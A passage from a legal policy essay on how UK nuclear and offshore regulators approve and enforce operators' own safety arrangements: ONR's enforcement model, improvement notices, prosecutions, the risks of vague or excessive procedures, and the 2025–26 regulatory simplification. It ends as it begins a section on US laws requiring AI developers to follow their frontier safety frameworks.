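Offshore oil and gas operators have a similar duty. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring every operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. Under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, an operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must then ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in it. Material changes to the safety case also need the regulator's acceptance, but the operator can make smaller ones itself.

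The offshore rules include a defence that nuclear operators don't have. An operator isn't guilty if it proves that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety in the circumstances, and that there was too little time to revise the safety case. (Another defence covers an operator that took all reasonable precautions but broke the procedure because somebody else failed to co-operate.) For example, suppose a procedure requires a crew to finish certain checks before leaving a compartment, and the compartment starts to fill with gas. A manager who orders everyone out at once has broken the procedure, but the operator has a good defence.

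A nuclear operator generally needs ONR's agreement to depart from an approved text. ONR can temporarily suspend an approved operating rule under LC 23(6) or extend a maintenance interval under LC 28(7), but in an emergency there may be no time to ask. ONR would be very unlikely to prosecute an operator that sensibly departed from the text without asking, but the operator would be relying on ONR's discretion, whereas an offshore operator could rely on the law.

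| | Approved arrangements under the licence | Approved security plan | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the text | Usually a duty to "implement" it; stricter for operating rules and maintenance intervals | Comply with all of it | Follow the procedures and arrangements in it |
| Changing the text | An offence without ONR's approval | No legal effect without ONR's approval | Material changes need the regulator's acceptance |
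| Departing from the text | ONR can suspend an operating rule or extend a maintenance interval | ONR can excuse matters unlikely to harm security | Defence if following it was not in the interests of health and safety and there was no time to revise it |
| Following a text that is too weak | An offence if the arrangements are inadequate | No offence under regulation 7 | No breach of this duty, but the general duties still apply |

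### Benefits and costs of approval

The main benefit of approval is that the company can't quietly weaken a rule it finds hard to keep. Suppose Sellafield's annual health checks had appeared only in an internal policy that the company could edit freely. It could have changed "annual" to "periodic" in 2020, and a prosecutor would then have had to argue about how often the checks had to happen. Approval also gives the prosecution a definite text that the company wrote and the regulator accepted, so there should be little dispute about which version applied.

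Requiring the regulator's approval delays improvements. ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for a permission request, though this varies with the scope and quality of the submission. That is reasonable for a new emergency plan but excessive for a better checklist. Staff facing this wait may save up small improvements or leave them out. The delay probably matters most for computer security, because attackers can change their methods much faster than an operator can get a plan amended.

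Nuclear safeguards rules, which require operators to account for their nuclear material, deal with part of this problem. Under the regulation headed *Replacement, amendment and revocation of accountancy and control plan*, an operator generally needs ONR's written consent to amend the approved parts of its plan. But if the facility's basic technical characteristics change in a way that affects the plan, the operator must amend the plan and send ONR the new version within 30 days. This exception seems sensible because it stops the approved text from becoming out of date when the facility changes.

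Approval can also shift responsibility to the regulator. If ONR prosecuted a licensee for having inadequate arrangements that ONR itself had approved, the approval would be the best evidence for the defence. ONR tries to prevent this shift by telling inspectors, in its guide to LC 23, that the licensee remains responsible for safety. Its *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the security assessment principles* makes the same point about security plans. ONR expressly based its approval of the Hinkley Point B plan on "the evidence sampled". It also warns inspectors against discussing proposals with a licensee too early or too often, partly because this could compromise ONR's independence and lead the licensee to assume that ONR has accepted a draft.

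The security regulations shift some responsibility from the operator to ONR. An operator that faithfully follows a weak plan commits no offence under regulation 7 if ONR has approved the plan, whereas under a licence condition a court could convict it for having inadequate arrangements. ONR can order the operator to submit a better plan, but how well a site is protected still depends heavily on ONR's judgement when it approves the plan and on how closely it watches afterwards. Outsiders can do little to correct a mistake because security plans are secret.

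## Notices, directions and how ONR decides what to enforce

ONR deals with most breaches without going to court. In the year to March 2025 it sent 33 enforcement letters, served nine improvement notices and issued one security direction, according to ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025). An improvement notice is an inspector's formal order to fix a breach of the law by a set date. Failing to comply with one is itself an offence, whatever the company's own arrangements require.

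### The steps short of prosecution

The mildest step is advice. An inspector tells the company, in person or in writing, what is wrong and why it matters. The next step is an enforcement letter, which identifies the precise legal duty and the date by which ONR expects the company to comply. ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (issue 5.6) is the guide inspectors use to choose a response. Under the EMM, a company commits no offence by ignoring a letter, but it can expect stronger action. ONR's enforcement policy statement adds that letters and written advice may be used in court, which would make it hard for a company that ignored them to claim it had not been warned.

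An inspector can serve an improvement notice on a company that is breaking the law, or that has broken it and seems likely to do so again. If the company made one mistake and has properly fixed the cause, there may be no basis for a notice, though ONR could still prosecute the company for the mistake. The inspector discusses the notice with the company before serving it and normally attaches a schedule of measures.

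A typical example is ONR's *Improvement Notice* (2024) to EDF about Heysham 1, a power station in Lancashire. In the inspector's opinion, EDF had not properly maintained a pressure system because it had not taken enough account of the manufacturer's instructions. The notice, dated 23 January, gave EDF until 30 April to take the measures listed in its schedule. EDF had 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides or the company withdraws it, but doesn't automatically change the compliance deadline. A company that only needs more time can ask the inspector for an extension before that date.

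Inspectors have other binding powers. A prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious personal injury, and it stays in force during an appeal. A security direction requires an operator to take a specific security measure, and ONR rarely publishes such directions. ONR can also give directions under the licence, such as an order to shut down a plant under LC 31(1).

| Step | Legal force | Appeal | If the company ignores it |
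|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | None | ONR may take a stronger step |
| Enforcement letter | None of its own | None | No new offence, but ONR will probably take a stronger step |
| Improvement notice | Binding | Employment tribunal, within 21 days; suspends the notice | An offence, with up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Prohibition notice | Binding | Employment tribunal; the notice stays in force | An offence |
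| Security direction | Binding | No special route in ONR's guide | ONR normally prosecutes |
| Direction under the licence | Binding through the licence condition | No special route in ONR's guide | A breach of the licence condition, and so an offence |

(Where the guide gives no special route, a company would presumably have to ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, for judicial review.)

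ONR doesn't have to take these steps in order. It may prosecute without any earlier warning, and it may prosecute a company for a breach as well as serving a notice about it.

A notice can also spare ONR a difficult argument about what "adequate" means. Suppose the company with the radiation alarm tests it only once a year, and an inspector thinks it should do so more often. ONR could serve an improvement notice requiring monthly tests from 1 June, instead of prosecuting the company for inadequate arrangements. If the company ignored the notice, ONR would mainly need the notice and evidence that nobody had done the tests to prosecute. To argue that yearly tests were adequate, the company would have to appeal to a tribunal, normally within 21 days.

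### How inspectors choose a response

Under the EMM, an inspector first sets a risk level by judging how bad the consequences of a breach were or could have been, and how good the company's control measures are.

| Consequences | Controls acceptable | Controls weakened | Controls absent or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Nominal | Substantial | Extreme |
| Significant | Nominal | Moderate | Substantial |
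| Minor | Nominal | Nominal | Moderate |

Serious consequences include death, major injury and significant radiation exposure of the public. Significant ones include reversible health effects and temporary disability. Controls are weakened if the company has some in place but has let standards slip, so that harm is possible. They are absent or inadequate if key controls are missing and harm is probable.

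The inspector then decides what kind of standard the company has failed to meet. A "defined" standard tells the company exactly what to do. An "established" standard sets a clear outcome but lets the company choose how to achieve it. An "interpretive" standard comes from common industry practice and is often not formally published. ONR expects to respond more firmly where the standard is well known. The inspector combines the type of standard with the risk level to get what ONR calls the baseline enforcement level.

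| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence powers; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence powers; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence powers |
| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence powers | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
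| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

Suppose the company missed the March alarm test altogether. An inspector might well class the possible consequences as serious, because if the alarm had failed, somebody in the store could have received a high dose of radiation without knowing it. The alarm passed its tests in February and April, and staff had other protection, so the controls were weakened rather than absent. That makes the risk substantial. The baseline is then an enforcement letter if the company fell short of an established standard, or a notice or an equivalent order if it fell short of a defined standard.

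Whether the standard is defined or established depends largely on who set the monthly interval. It would be defined if regulations required a monthly test, but here the company chose the interval in its own maintenance schedule. A strict inspector could argue that the standard is still defined, because LC 28(6) makes the schedule binding once the company has written it. But ONR tells inspectors to consider how much freedom the company has to decide how to comply, and this company chose the interval, so the standard is probably established. ONR's response to the missed test would then be weaker than if regulations had set the interval, even though the danger is the same.

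If the company did the test and only the engineer's signature was missing, the response would be weaker still. An inspector would probably find the controls acceptable and the risk nominal, which calls for no action where the standard is an established one. ONR has a separate table for paperwork duties that don't control a risk themselves. It includes a very similar example, in which a competent person has thoroughly examined lifting equipment but there is no physical evidence of the examination. ONR treats this as a minor shortfall that calls for advice. So although the missing signature is probably an offence under LC 24(1), the company could expect advice at most.

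### Adjusting the baseline

The inspector can strengthen the response because of what ONR knows about the company. These factors include actual harm, a poor inspection record, earlier enforcement on the same issue, and deliberately breaking the law to save money. If ONR had already sent the company a letter about missed alarm tests, the inspector could reasonably serve a notice after the next missed test. The factors can only strengthen the response, so a good record doesn't lower it below the baseline.

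Wider considerations can make the response stricter or more lenient, including the public interest, the effect on other companies and whether the action would create a risk elsewhere. A senior inspector reviews any decision where formal enforcement is a realistic possibility. A reviewer who chooses a response below the baseline must justify it in writing, and someone independent, usually the head of the relevant profession within ONR, checks the justification.

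That is a sensible precaution against an inspector who has become too friendly with a site, but the earlier steps still depend on judgement. Two competent inspectors could easily disagree about whether controls are weakened or absent, and the answer can decide whether a company gets a letter or ONR considers prosecution.

### Why good practice is usually the benchmark

Some licence conditions contain defined standards, such as LC 13's minimum of seven members for the nuclear safety committee. But the duty to "make and implement adequate arrangements" only sets a goal, so ONR treats it as an established standard and tells inspectors to look to relevant good practice. This means the standards and methods that ONR accepts as showing what the law requires in a given area.

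Inspectors therefore usually measure a company against good practice rather than its own text. Suppose two companies test this kind of alarm monthly, which is good practice, but the first company's procedure requires monthly tests and the second's requires weekly ones. An inspector who compared both with good practice would find no gap at either site, even though the second company breaks its own rule about three weeks in four. The inspector might still worry about a company that ignores its own procedures, and a prosecutor could still rely on LC 24 or LC 28(6). But in practice, a company that writes a stricter rule than it needs runs less risk than the wording of the licence suggests.

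This approach gives great weight to guidance that Parliament never passed. In 2026 ONR published a policy on how inspectors should use relevant good practice. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. Inspectors may draw on approved codes of practice, ONR's own guidance, and wider industry and international sources.

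ONR does judge a company's security against the text of its own approved plan. In ONR's examples, a site whose security bears "little or no resemblance" to its plan shows a total absence of compliance, which normally calls for a notice or direction. Repeated or systemic differences from the plan normally call for a letter, and minor ones for advice. This is much more lenient than the wording of the security regulations.

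ONR takes a similar approach to nuclear safeguards. In 2024/25 somebody broke an International Atomic Energy Agency seal on a plutonium store. The agency also had cameras on the store, and Sellafield investigated the cause. ONR sent an enforcement letter because staff had not followed Sellafield's agreed processes, and because inspectors might have had to verify the material again if the cameras had failed too.

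### When ONR prosecutes

The EMM can only suggest that an inspector consider prosecution. The enforcement policy statement, which takes priority over it, lists the circumstances in which ONR normally prosecutes, or recommends prosecution in Scotland:

- a breach of the law caused a death;
- the offence is grave enough, given the actual or potential harm or the offender's record;
- the offender showed reckless disregard for safety, security or safeguards requirements;
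- there have been repeated breaches that create significant risk, or persistent and significant poor compliance;
- the company manages its legal duties far below the required standard, and this creates significant risk;
- the company has failed to comply with a notice or direction;
- somebody wilfully gave false information, or intended to deceive, about a matter that creates significant risk;
- somebody intentionally obstructed an inspector.

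ONR will also consider prosecution to deter other companies, or where a company let a significant risk continue despite warnings from its workers.

A company's failure to follow its own arrangements isn't on the list by itself. It can lead to prosecution if it is reckless, persistent or dangerous enough, and the Sellafield computer security case, with its four years of failings, seems to fit the entry on persistent poor compliance. Failing to comply with a notice or direction is on the list, whether or not it creates a risk. ONR doesn't usually consider prosecution for paperwork failings that create no risk, unless the company has ignored a notice or direction about them.

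In England and Wales, every prosecution must also pass two tests from the Code for Crown Prosecutors. There must be enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and prosecution must be in the public interest. The missing signature could well pass the evidential test, since the form is proof of the omission. It would probably fail the public interest test, because the alarm worked and the cost of a court case would be out of proportion to the lapse. In Scotland, the Procurator Fiscal, the public prosecutor, decides whether to prosecute and can act without a recommendation from ONR.

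### Improvement notices since 2022

ONR's announcements and reports describe at least 16 improvement notices served between 2022 and mid-2026. Only one appears to rest on a licence condition. (HSE had also served two notices over the THORP leak.) The others whose legal basis is known were served under ordinary health and safety law, including regulations on pressure systems, construction and hazardous substances.

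The one licence-condition notice followed an accident at Hartlepool power station on 9 November 2025. Two EDF technicians were doing maintenance when a joint came apart on a pressurised hydraulic oil system. The oil reached both of them, and they went to hospital as a precaution. ONR (2026) found that EDF had not given them the information they needed to work safely, and served a notice under paragraphs 1, 6 and 8 of LC 28.

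Because ONR cited both LC 28(1) and LC 28(6), it didn't have to choose whether EDF had a poor document or had failed to follow a good one, much as with the LC 24 charge in the THORP case. ONR didn't publish what EDF's instructions told the technicians, so it isn't clear which was the bigger problem. EDF originally had until 17 April 2026 to comply. ONR's *Short extension to Hartlepool improvement notice* (2026) gave it more time to show that its arrangements were suitable, including that staff doing this maintenance had access to the information they needed.

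Several notices under other laws also concerned written procedures or plans. At Aldermaston in August 2024, AWE's workers damaged an explosive component while assembling a unit for a test. ONR (2024) blamed their failure to follow the appropriate handling procedures. According to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*, the notice required AWE to strengthen planning, oversight and control in the centre where the accident happened, not just to make people follow the procedures.

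Two EDF stations had the opposite problem in 2022, because their documents were incomplete. The law on pressure systems requires written schemes for examining the equipment. An inspection at Hartlepool found that EDF's schemes had left some items out, so staff could have followed them perfectly and never examined those items. EDF then checked Heysham 1, its sister station, and found similar breaches there, as ONR's *EDF complies with improvement notices* (2022) explains.

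At Torness in Scotland, ONR served two notices on EDF and two on its contractor Trillium Flow Services after workers may have been exposed to asbestos in a valve in March 2026. One of EDF's notices was for failing to maintain a written plan of where asbestos is or may be on the site. EDF now has until 27 January 2027 to comply with that notice, according to nuclear-news' *Extensions to improvement notices following asbestos shortfalls at Torness* (2026).

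Inspectors can sometimes require a company to write better arrangements and carry them out without using a licence condition. In a notice served under general health and safety law, ONR (2026) ordered EDF to "review, revise and implement arrangements" for making sure that portable 415-volt equipment at Hunterston B was properly built, maintained, tested and controlled. This wording is very close to the licence formula.

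Notices can be slow. The asbestos plan may not be in order until ten months after the incident that exposed the problem. In June 2026 ONR (2026) served a notice on Sellafield over its supervision of contractors, 14 months after steel ropes fell from a crane that contractors were working on.

They also don't always prevent similar breaches. EDF received a direction about pressure systems at Heysham 1 in December 2020 and complied with it the next year, according to ONR's *Hundreds of safety, security and safeguarding inspections carried out by UK's nuclear* (2021). It then received the 2022 notice for its incomplete schemes and the January 2024 notice for poor maintenance, both under the same regulations. These were different failings, so each remedy may have fixed the one it addressed. But three formal actions in just over three years suggest a wider weakness that ONR was correcting one part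 at a time.

Hartlepool has a similar history. Besides the 2022 and 2026 notices, it received one in May 2025 after a defective light fitting burned a scaffolder's neck. ONR (2025) found that EDF had known about the defect for about four months but had not correctly assessed the risk. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) says that ONR has since moved the station into "significantly enhanced regulatory attention", a category that brings closer oversight, because the number of reportable events and other indicators had worsened. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) reports that the station was still in this category in October 2026. The category has no legal force of its own, but ONR has attached a range of actions to it and is monitoring whether EDF carries them out.

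### How often breaches lead to enforcement

ONR began no prosecutions in 2021, though it issued three directions. Its report for 2024/25 records one completed case, in which a two-tonne counterweight fell and seriously injured a scaffolder at Dungeness B power station. EDF was fined £533,333 and Trillium £100,000 under section 3(1), one of the general duties. The Sellafield computer security case also ended that year, so at least two prosecutions ended in 2024/25, compared with the nine improvement notices and 33 letters.

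All these numbers are small compared with the more than 1,000 incidents that licensees and others reported to ONR in 2024/25, though many of those incidents involved no breach of the law. ONR took no further action on 61% of them and left 36% to routine follow-up. It investigated or made preliminary enquiries into only 25.

The reports included 114 incidents categorised as licence-condition non-compliance, compared with a three-year average of 76. ONR attributes the increase to Sellafield's greater willingness to report breaches of approved procedures, and treated most of these incidents as minor and needing no further action. Many could probably have supported a charge in theory. Prosecuting more of them might make staff follow procedures more carefully, but it would also give companies a reason to classify borderline lapses as too small to report. ONR relies heavily on those reports because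 its inspectors see only a sample of what happens on each site.

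## Vague arrangements and what stops licensees writing them

If a company can commit a crime by breaking its own rules, it has a legal incentive to write rules that promise very little. Several things push licensees towards clearer text, including the requirement that arrangements be "adequate" and ONR's checks on wording, but they all have gaps. There is no direct evidence that licensees write vaguely to limit their liability, and the best-documented problem with their paperwork is excessive volume.

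In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own rules, that a government agency approve them or send back weak ones, and that breaking the approved rules be an offence. He thought rules written for one company could be simpler and more specific than rules for a whole industry, which would make convictions easier. But he also recognised that companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. Nuclear licensing resembles his scheme, except that ONR approves only a small part of what licensees write.

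### One rule written three ways

In an invented example, an alarm on 3 March warns that the water level in a waste storage pond is low. An operator silences it, and nobody investigates the cause until 24 March. The company's operating instructions contain one of these three rules.

| Rule | What the prosecution has to prove | The three-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Review alarms regularly" | The company's reviews were not regular | Probably not a provable breach |
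| "Review alarms at intervals suited to their importance" | How important this alarm was, and that three weeks was too long for it | Arguable, with experts on both sides |
| "The shift manager reviews every alarm within 24 hours and records it" | The alarm sounded, and the shift manager did not review and record it by the next day | A clear breach |

"Regularly" can mean often, or just at even intervals, so a company that reviewed its alarms every January could argue that it complied. The rule doesn't specify who does the review, which makes it hard to blame any one person. It also doesn't require a record, so a missing record proves little. The prosecution would probably need evidence that reviews had stopped altogether.

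The second rule sounds more responsible, and it at least lets the prosecution argue that a pond alarm can't wait three weeks. But the company's engineers, who know the pond better than any outside expert, may say that the level falls slowly and three weeks was fine. The rule also adds very little to the licence, because "suited to their importance" is close to what "adequate" already requires. The rule would be much stronger if the company also had a written list ranking its alarms and giving an interval for each.

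Deciding whether the third rule was broken doesn't require an expert, because the control system's log shows when the alarm sounded and the review record shows when the shift manager dealt with it, or that nobody did. The rule also makes it easier to prosecute the shift manager personally.

In the 2024 Sellafield computer security case, the requirement for annual health checks was like the 24-hour rule, while the charge about "adequate protection" of sensitive information was more like the second rule.

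Even under the 24-hour rule, a shift manager could tick "reviewed" beside 40 alarms every morning without thinking about any of them, much as the Sellafield foreman in 1994 certified that an empty flask was full of water. The company could also soften the rule by writing that the shift manager "should normally" review alarms within 24 hours. Staff would probably act as before, but the company could argue that the sentence was only advice.

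A company can also keep the strict wording and narrow what it covers. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied this behaviour in company finance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) and called it creative compliance. For example, a company might keep debt out of its group accounts by borrowing through a business designed to fall just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This would obey the words of the law but defeat their purpose. Similarly, a licensee could promise to review every "Category A" alarm within 24 hours, then move its more troublesome alarms into Category B.

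McBarnet and Whelan wrote about rules made by the state, where precise wording gives companies something to work around. A licensee writes both the rule and its definitions, so it can choose between vague wording and a narrow definition. On paper, the licence deals with the narrow definition fairly well, because a company that followed its arrangements perfectly may still be guilty of having inadequate ones if Category B contains alarms that matter.

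### What pushes licensees towards clearer text

The requirement that arrangements be adequate also covers vague rules. An alarm procedure that consisted only of "review alarms regularly" would probably be inadequate, because a new shift manager couldn't work out from it what to do on a given shift. The company could then be guilty even if its staff had reviewed every alarm promptly.

It is hard to prove that a vague arrangement is inadequate, because no court has settled what counts as inadequate and the licensee can point to everything else it has written on the subject. An inspector who finds a vague procedure will usually just ask for a clearer one, and the licensee can supply it without being penalised for the years when the old text applied. A licensee that expects this loses little by starting with a vague procedure.

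ONR also checks the wording itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's licensing guide says it reviews arrangements to make sure they are "clear and unambiguous". For operating rules, ONR is more specific and treats poor wording that makes a rule unclear as below standard, which can lead to enforcement. It suggests that licensees take advice from human factors experts, who study how people use equipment and instructions. It also expects the operating instructions for checking these rules to make six things explicit:

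- what staff have to check;
- in what circumstances they check it;
- what result is acceptable;
- how often they check it;
- what records they make;
- who is responsible.

The 24-hour rule covers nearly all of these. "Review alarms regularly" covers only the first, and barely that.

This would be a strong safeguard if ONR applied it to everything, but ONR's enforcement policy statement says that inspectors check a sample of arrangements. ONR also tells them to concentrate on the operating rules that matter most to safety, which is sensible but leaves more room for poor wording in the rest. An instruction can also be clear to staff without being much use in court. A crew that has run the pond for ten years may know what "keep an eye on the level" means, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the crew hadn't done it.

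Some conditions make vague drafting difficult by requiring particular details. A maintenance schedule under LC 28 has to contain intervals, so "test the pumps regularly" isn't enough. LC 23 requires limits, and LC 24(2) requires the instructions needed for safety. But the company still proposes the numbers. A rule that the shift manager must review every alarm within 90 days is just as precise as the 24-hour rule and far easier to keep, so the prosecution would again have to argue that the rule was inadequate.

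These conditions also deal mostly with plant and how staff operate it. Subjects such as training and organisational capability depend on the general formula, and vague text is probably most likely to remain there.

ONR partly makes up for this by expecting documents that the conditions don't formally require. LC 26, on control and supervision, doesn't require the licensee to make arrangements, but ONR says a licensee will need some arrangements, process or procedures to be sure that it complies. A licensee that ignores its supervision procedure doesn't automatically breach LC 26, though. The prosecution has to prove that a suitably qualified person wasn't in control of the work, unless the procedure is also an operating instruction under LC 24.

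The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could add a condition to the company's licence requiring a review of every alarm within 24 hours, which would apply however the company had worded its own arrangements. But ONR says it doesn't often add or vary conditions. It has kept to its standard set for about 30 years, partly because this means less administration for licensees and for itself.

A special condition would also mean that ONR had written the alarm rule, which would give the company an excuse if 24 hours turned out to be too long. An improvement notice is usually a better response to one bad procedure. The power to vary conditions may still push licensees to write clear rules, because a licensee that keeps refusing risks having ONR write one for it. How often this happens is hard to know, since conversations between ONR and licensees about it rarely become public.

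The most effective pressure to write clear arrangements may come from operators' need to know what to do, rather than from licence conditions. If a plant manager let lawyers blur the instructions, different shifts would soon do different things. Vague rules are also little help against a charge under the general duties, as Sellafield's 2019 conviction over the plutonium injury suggests. Prosecutions for breaching licence conditions are so rare that vague wording probably has little legal benefit anyway.

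### What inspectors have found

The lack of direct evidence that licensees draft vaguely on purpose is only weak evidence that they don't. Companies keep their drafts and legal advice private, and an inspector can usually see that a procedure is unclear but not why.

The most useful example of unclear arrangements is in ONR's *Fire & Explosion Hazards Inspection*, which records a two-day inspection in July 2024 at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory near Preston. The site calls its lowest tier of operating rules "operating assumptions". Inspectors found that the process for complying with them was unclear, and that staff applied it inconsistently in the areas they sampled. One inspector compared a hazard study with the operating instructions and found that the instructions identified the high-level safety actions but not the operating assumptions. The inspector advised the company to consider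 adding the assumptions.

ONR rated the site amber for LC 23 and green for the four other licence conditions it inspected. The inspector who gave the amber rating was more concerned about the fire safety case than about wording. The case treated groups of faults separately and didn't cover how a fire might spread and affect several at once.

The inspectors also noticed that the company let them enter a hydrogen storage compound without anti-static clothing and footwear, although a site standard called for both. This looks like a straightforward breach of the company's own rule, but ONR advised the company to clarify the clothing requirements, and the company agreed. That was probably the quickest way to make the compound safer, but ONR treated a failure to follow the rule as a problem with its wording. A company could benefit from this leniency even if its rules were clear.

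ONR planned to follow up both problems, but its record of the inspection doesn't show whether Springfields rewrote anything. It also gives no sign that the company left the text unclear on purpose. A simpler explanation is that the people who write the rules pay the least attention to the lowest tier.

Of the prosecutions on record, the THORP case is the closest to an example of a regulator asking a licensee to rewrite its arrangements. But the sampling instructions seem to have been more incomplete than vague, and HSE recommended better ones only after the leak.

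### Whether it is fair to punish a breach of vague text

Suppose ONR prosecuted the company with the pond alarm for failing to review its alarms "regularly". The company could object that it could not have known that three weeks was too long. This is a serious objection in criminal law. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), a case about public nuisance, Lord Bingham said that nobody should be punished under a law unless the law is clear enough for them to know beforehand what it forbids.

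The obvious reply is that the company chose the word and could have written "weekly" or "within 24 hours" instead. If a licensee's own vagueness were a complete defence, every licensee would have a reason to be vague. Courts also expect more from professionals. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar complaint from a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell. It held that a law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that people who run a business can be expected to take special care over its risks. A nuclear licensee can consult its lawyers, its safety engineers and its regulator.

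This reply is fairly convincing for the company but much weaker for its staff. The shift manager on duty in March probably didn't write the rule and may have had no power to change it. Individuals can also be guilty under section 4(10) of the Nuclear Installations Act, and it would be harsh to convict someone for guessing wrongly what "regularly" meant.

A court might also be reluctant to interpret vague wording against the company that wrote it. Courts often do this in contract law, but in criminal law real doubt about what a rule forbids normally helps the defendant. No reported nuclear case decides which approach applies to a licensee's own procedure. The prosecution could avoid the problem by charging the company with having inadequate arrangements. "Adequate" is vague too, but English criminal law has long used similar standards, such as "reasonably practicable".

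ONR's guidance could help to show that the company had been warned. If ONR had advised reviewing important alarms within a day, the company could hardly claim to be surprised that three weeks was too long. But the guidance isn't mandatory, and if prosecutors used it to fill every gap in a company's written arrangements, it would become mandatory in practice.

It is usually fairer for ONR to write to the company first, or serve a notice that sets out what "regularly" has to mean. The drawback is that a company with vague rules escapes prosecution for its first breach, while a company with a clear rule could in theory be prosecuted the first time it breaks it.

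### When companies write too much

In 2025 the government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that safety cases and other documents have become so long and technical that people can't "see the wood for the trees", which looks like the opposite problem to vague drafting. The approvals for a single project can produce tens of thousands of pages. Companies have also been slow to simplify operating procedures that need several levels of authorisation.

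Companies write many extra promises into their arrangements, even though each one creates another possible offence. Fingleton says they do this to avoid arguments with regulators. A challenge from ONR can delay a project, and many nuclear companies have weak financial reasons to keep costs down. The consultants who do much of the assessment work also gain from complexity. In the covering letter, Fingleton also complains of "complex procedures as protection", meaning that people can excuse a poor outcome by showing that they followed the process. Most companies apparently fear looking careless more than they fear being prosecuted for breaking an unnecessary rule.

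Julia Black, a legal scholar who studied financial regulation, described a similar pattern in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Regulators set broad principles partly to give firms freedom, but firms unsure what will satisfy the regulator may act cautiously and all do much the same thing. They may also treat guidance as a detailed rulebook.

Fingleton gives two examples of this. One company told the Taskforce that it had not used modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. In the other, Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, a standard feature of that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative design needed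 a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after a lot of extra time and expense.

The Taskforce's report doesn't cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, and the Taskforce's job was to look for ways to speed things up. Both make it hard to tell how typical the case studies are. But the government, ONR and senior people in the industry have all accepted that safety cases need simplifying, so the general complaint is probably right.

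More pages don't necessarily mean clearer duties. A 400-page alarm procedure may describe the history of every sensor without specifying who has to look at an alarm or by when. Fingleton says that companies have put technical detail ahead of clarity and usability. A company could therefore have far too many documents that contain little a prosecutor could use.

Too many precise rules cause a different problem, which is that staff stop following them. Suppose the pond's control room gets 2,000 alarms a day, most of them trivial. No shift manager could properly review them all within 24 hours, so staff would either tick the boxes without a proper review or ignore the rule. HSE's *Reducing Error and Influencing Behaviour* (1999) calls this a routine violation, meaning breaking the rule has become the normal way to work. Something similar happened at THORP, where supervisors routinely left a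 gauge in alarm. If everyone breaks a rule every day, the company is constantly committing offences, and prosecuting one of them looks arbitrary. Staff may also stop taking the important rules seriously.

The Taskforce doesn't show that this is common. Fingleton worries more about "slavish compliance", where staff follow complex procedures without understanding what they are for. This is just as much a problem for a system that punishes companies for breaking their own rules, because prosecutors can't point to a broken instruction if staff followed every one and still missed the danger.

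The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), calls safety cases "excessively detailed" and says they will become short, practical statements that companies own and understand. The government wants the industry to use the new methods fully in its safety documents by summer 2027. It also says companies shouldn't write special nuclear arrangements for ordinary work such as scaffolding, where the safety case already covers any nuclear risk. Companies would still owe the general duties to people doing that work. Some licence conditions might also stop applying to facilities where they aren't relevant.

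On the same day, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wrote to companies and regulators asking them to remove duplicated or "gold-plated" processes and to reply within six months with the savings they expected (UK government, *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*, 2026). Site operators' senior executives had already promised ONR that they would simplify their safety cases (ONR, *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, 2026). In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or planned to change to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

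Progress has been slower than the government promised. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations by the end of September 2026. Some of the government's work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

Simplification could make licensees' rules either easier or harder to enforce. If the company with the pond stopped requiring reviews of trivial alarms, its shift managers could meet the 24-hour limit for the rest, and a breach would be a sign of a real problem. But the company could also simplify the procedure by replacing "within 24 hours" with "at intervals suited to their importance". That sounds more proportionate, as ministers have asked, but it would be much harder to prove that anyone had broken it. Fingleton recognises part of this danger, warning that simplification by people who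 don't understand the risks could become a pretext for "unchecked shortcuts". ONR will probably limit how far companies can go, because, as 39 Essex Chambers points out, safety cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy it. That protects the engineering analysis better than it protects the 24-hour limit, which is a few words in an operating instruction that ONR may never sample.

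## Laws that require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks

California and New York have passed laws that make it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own frontier AI framework, the document setting out how it will assess and limit severe risks. EU law has a similar but less direct effect. All three laws rely on civil penalties, and neither American law requires the framework to be adequate. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty under any of them. California brought its biggest case against an AI developer under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

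### California's SB 53

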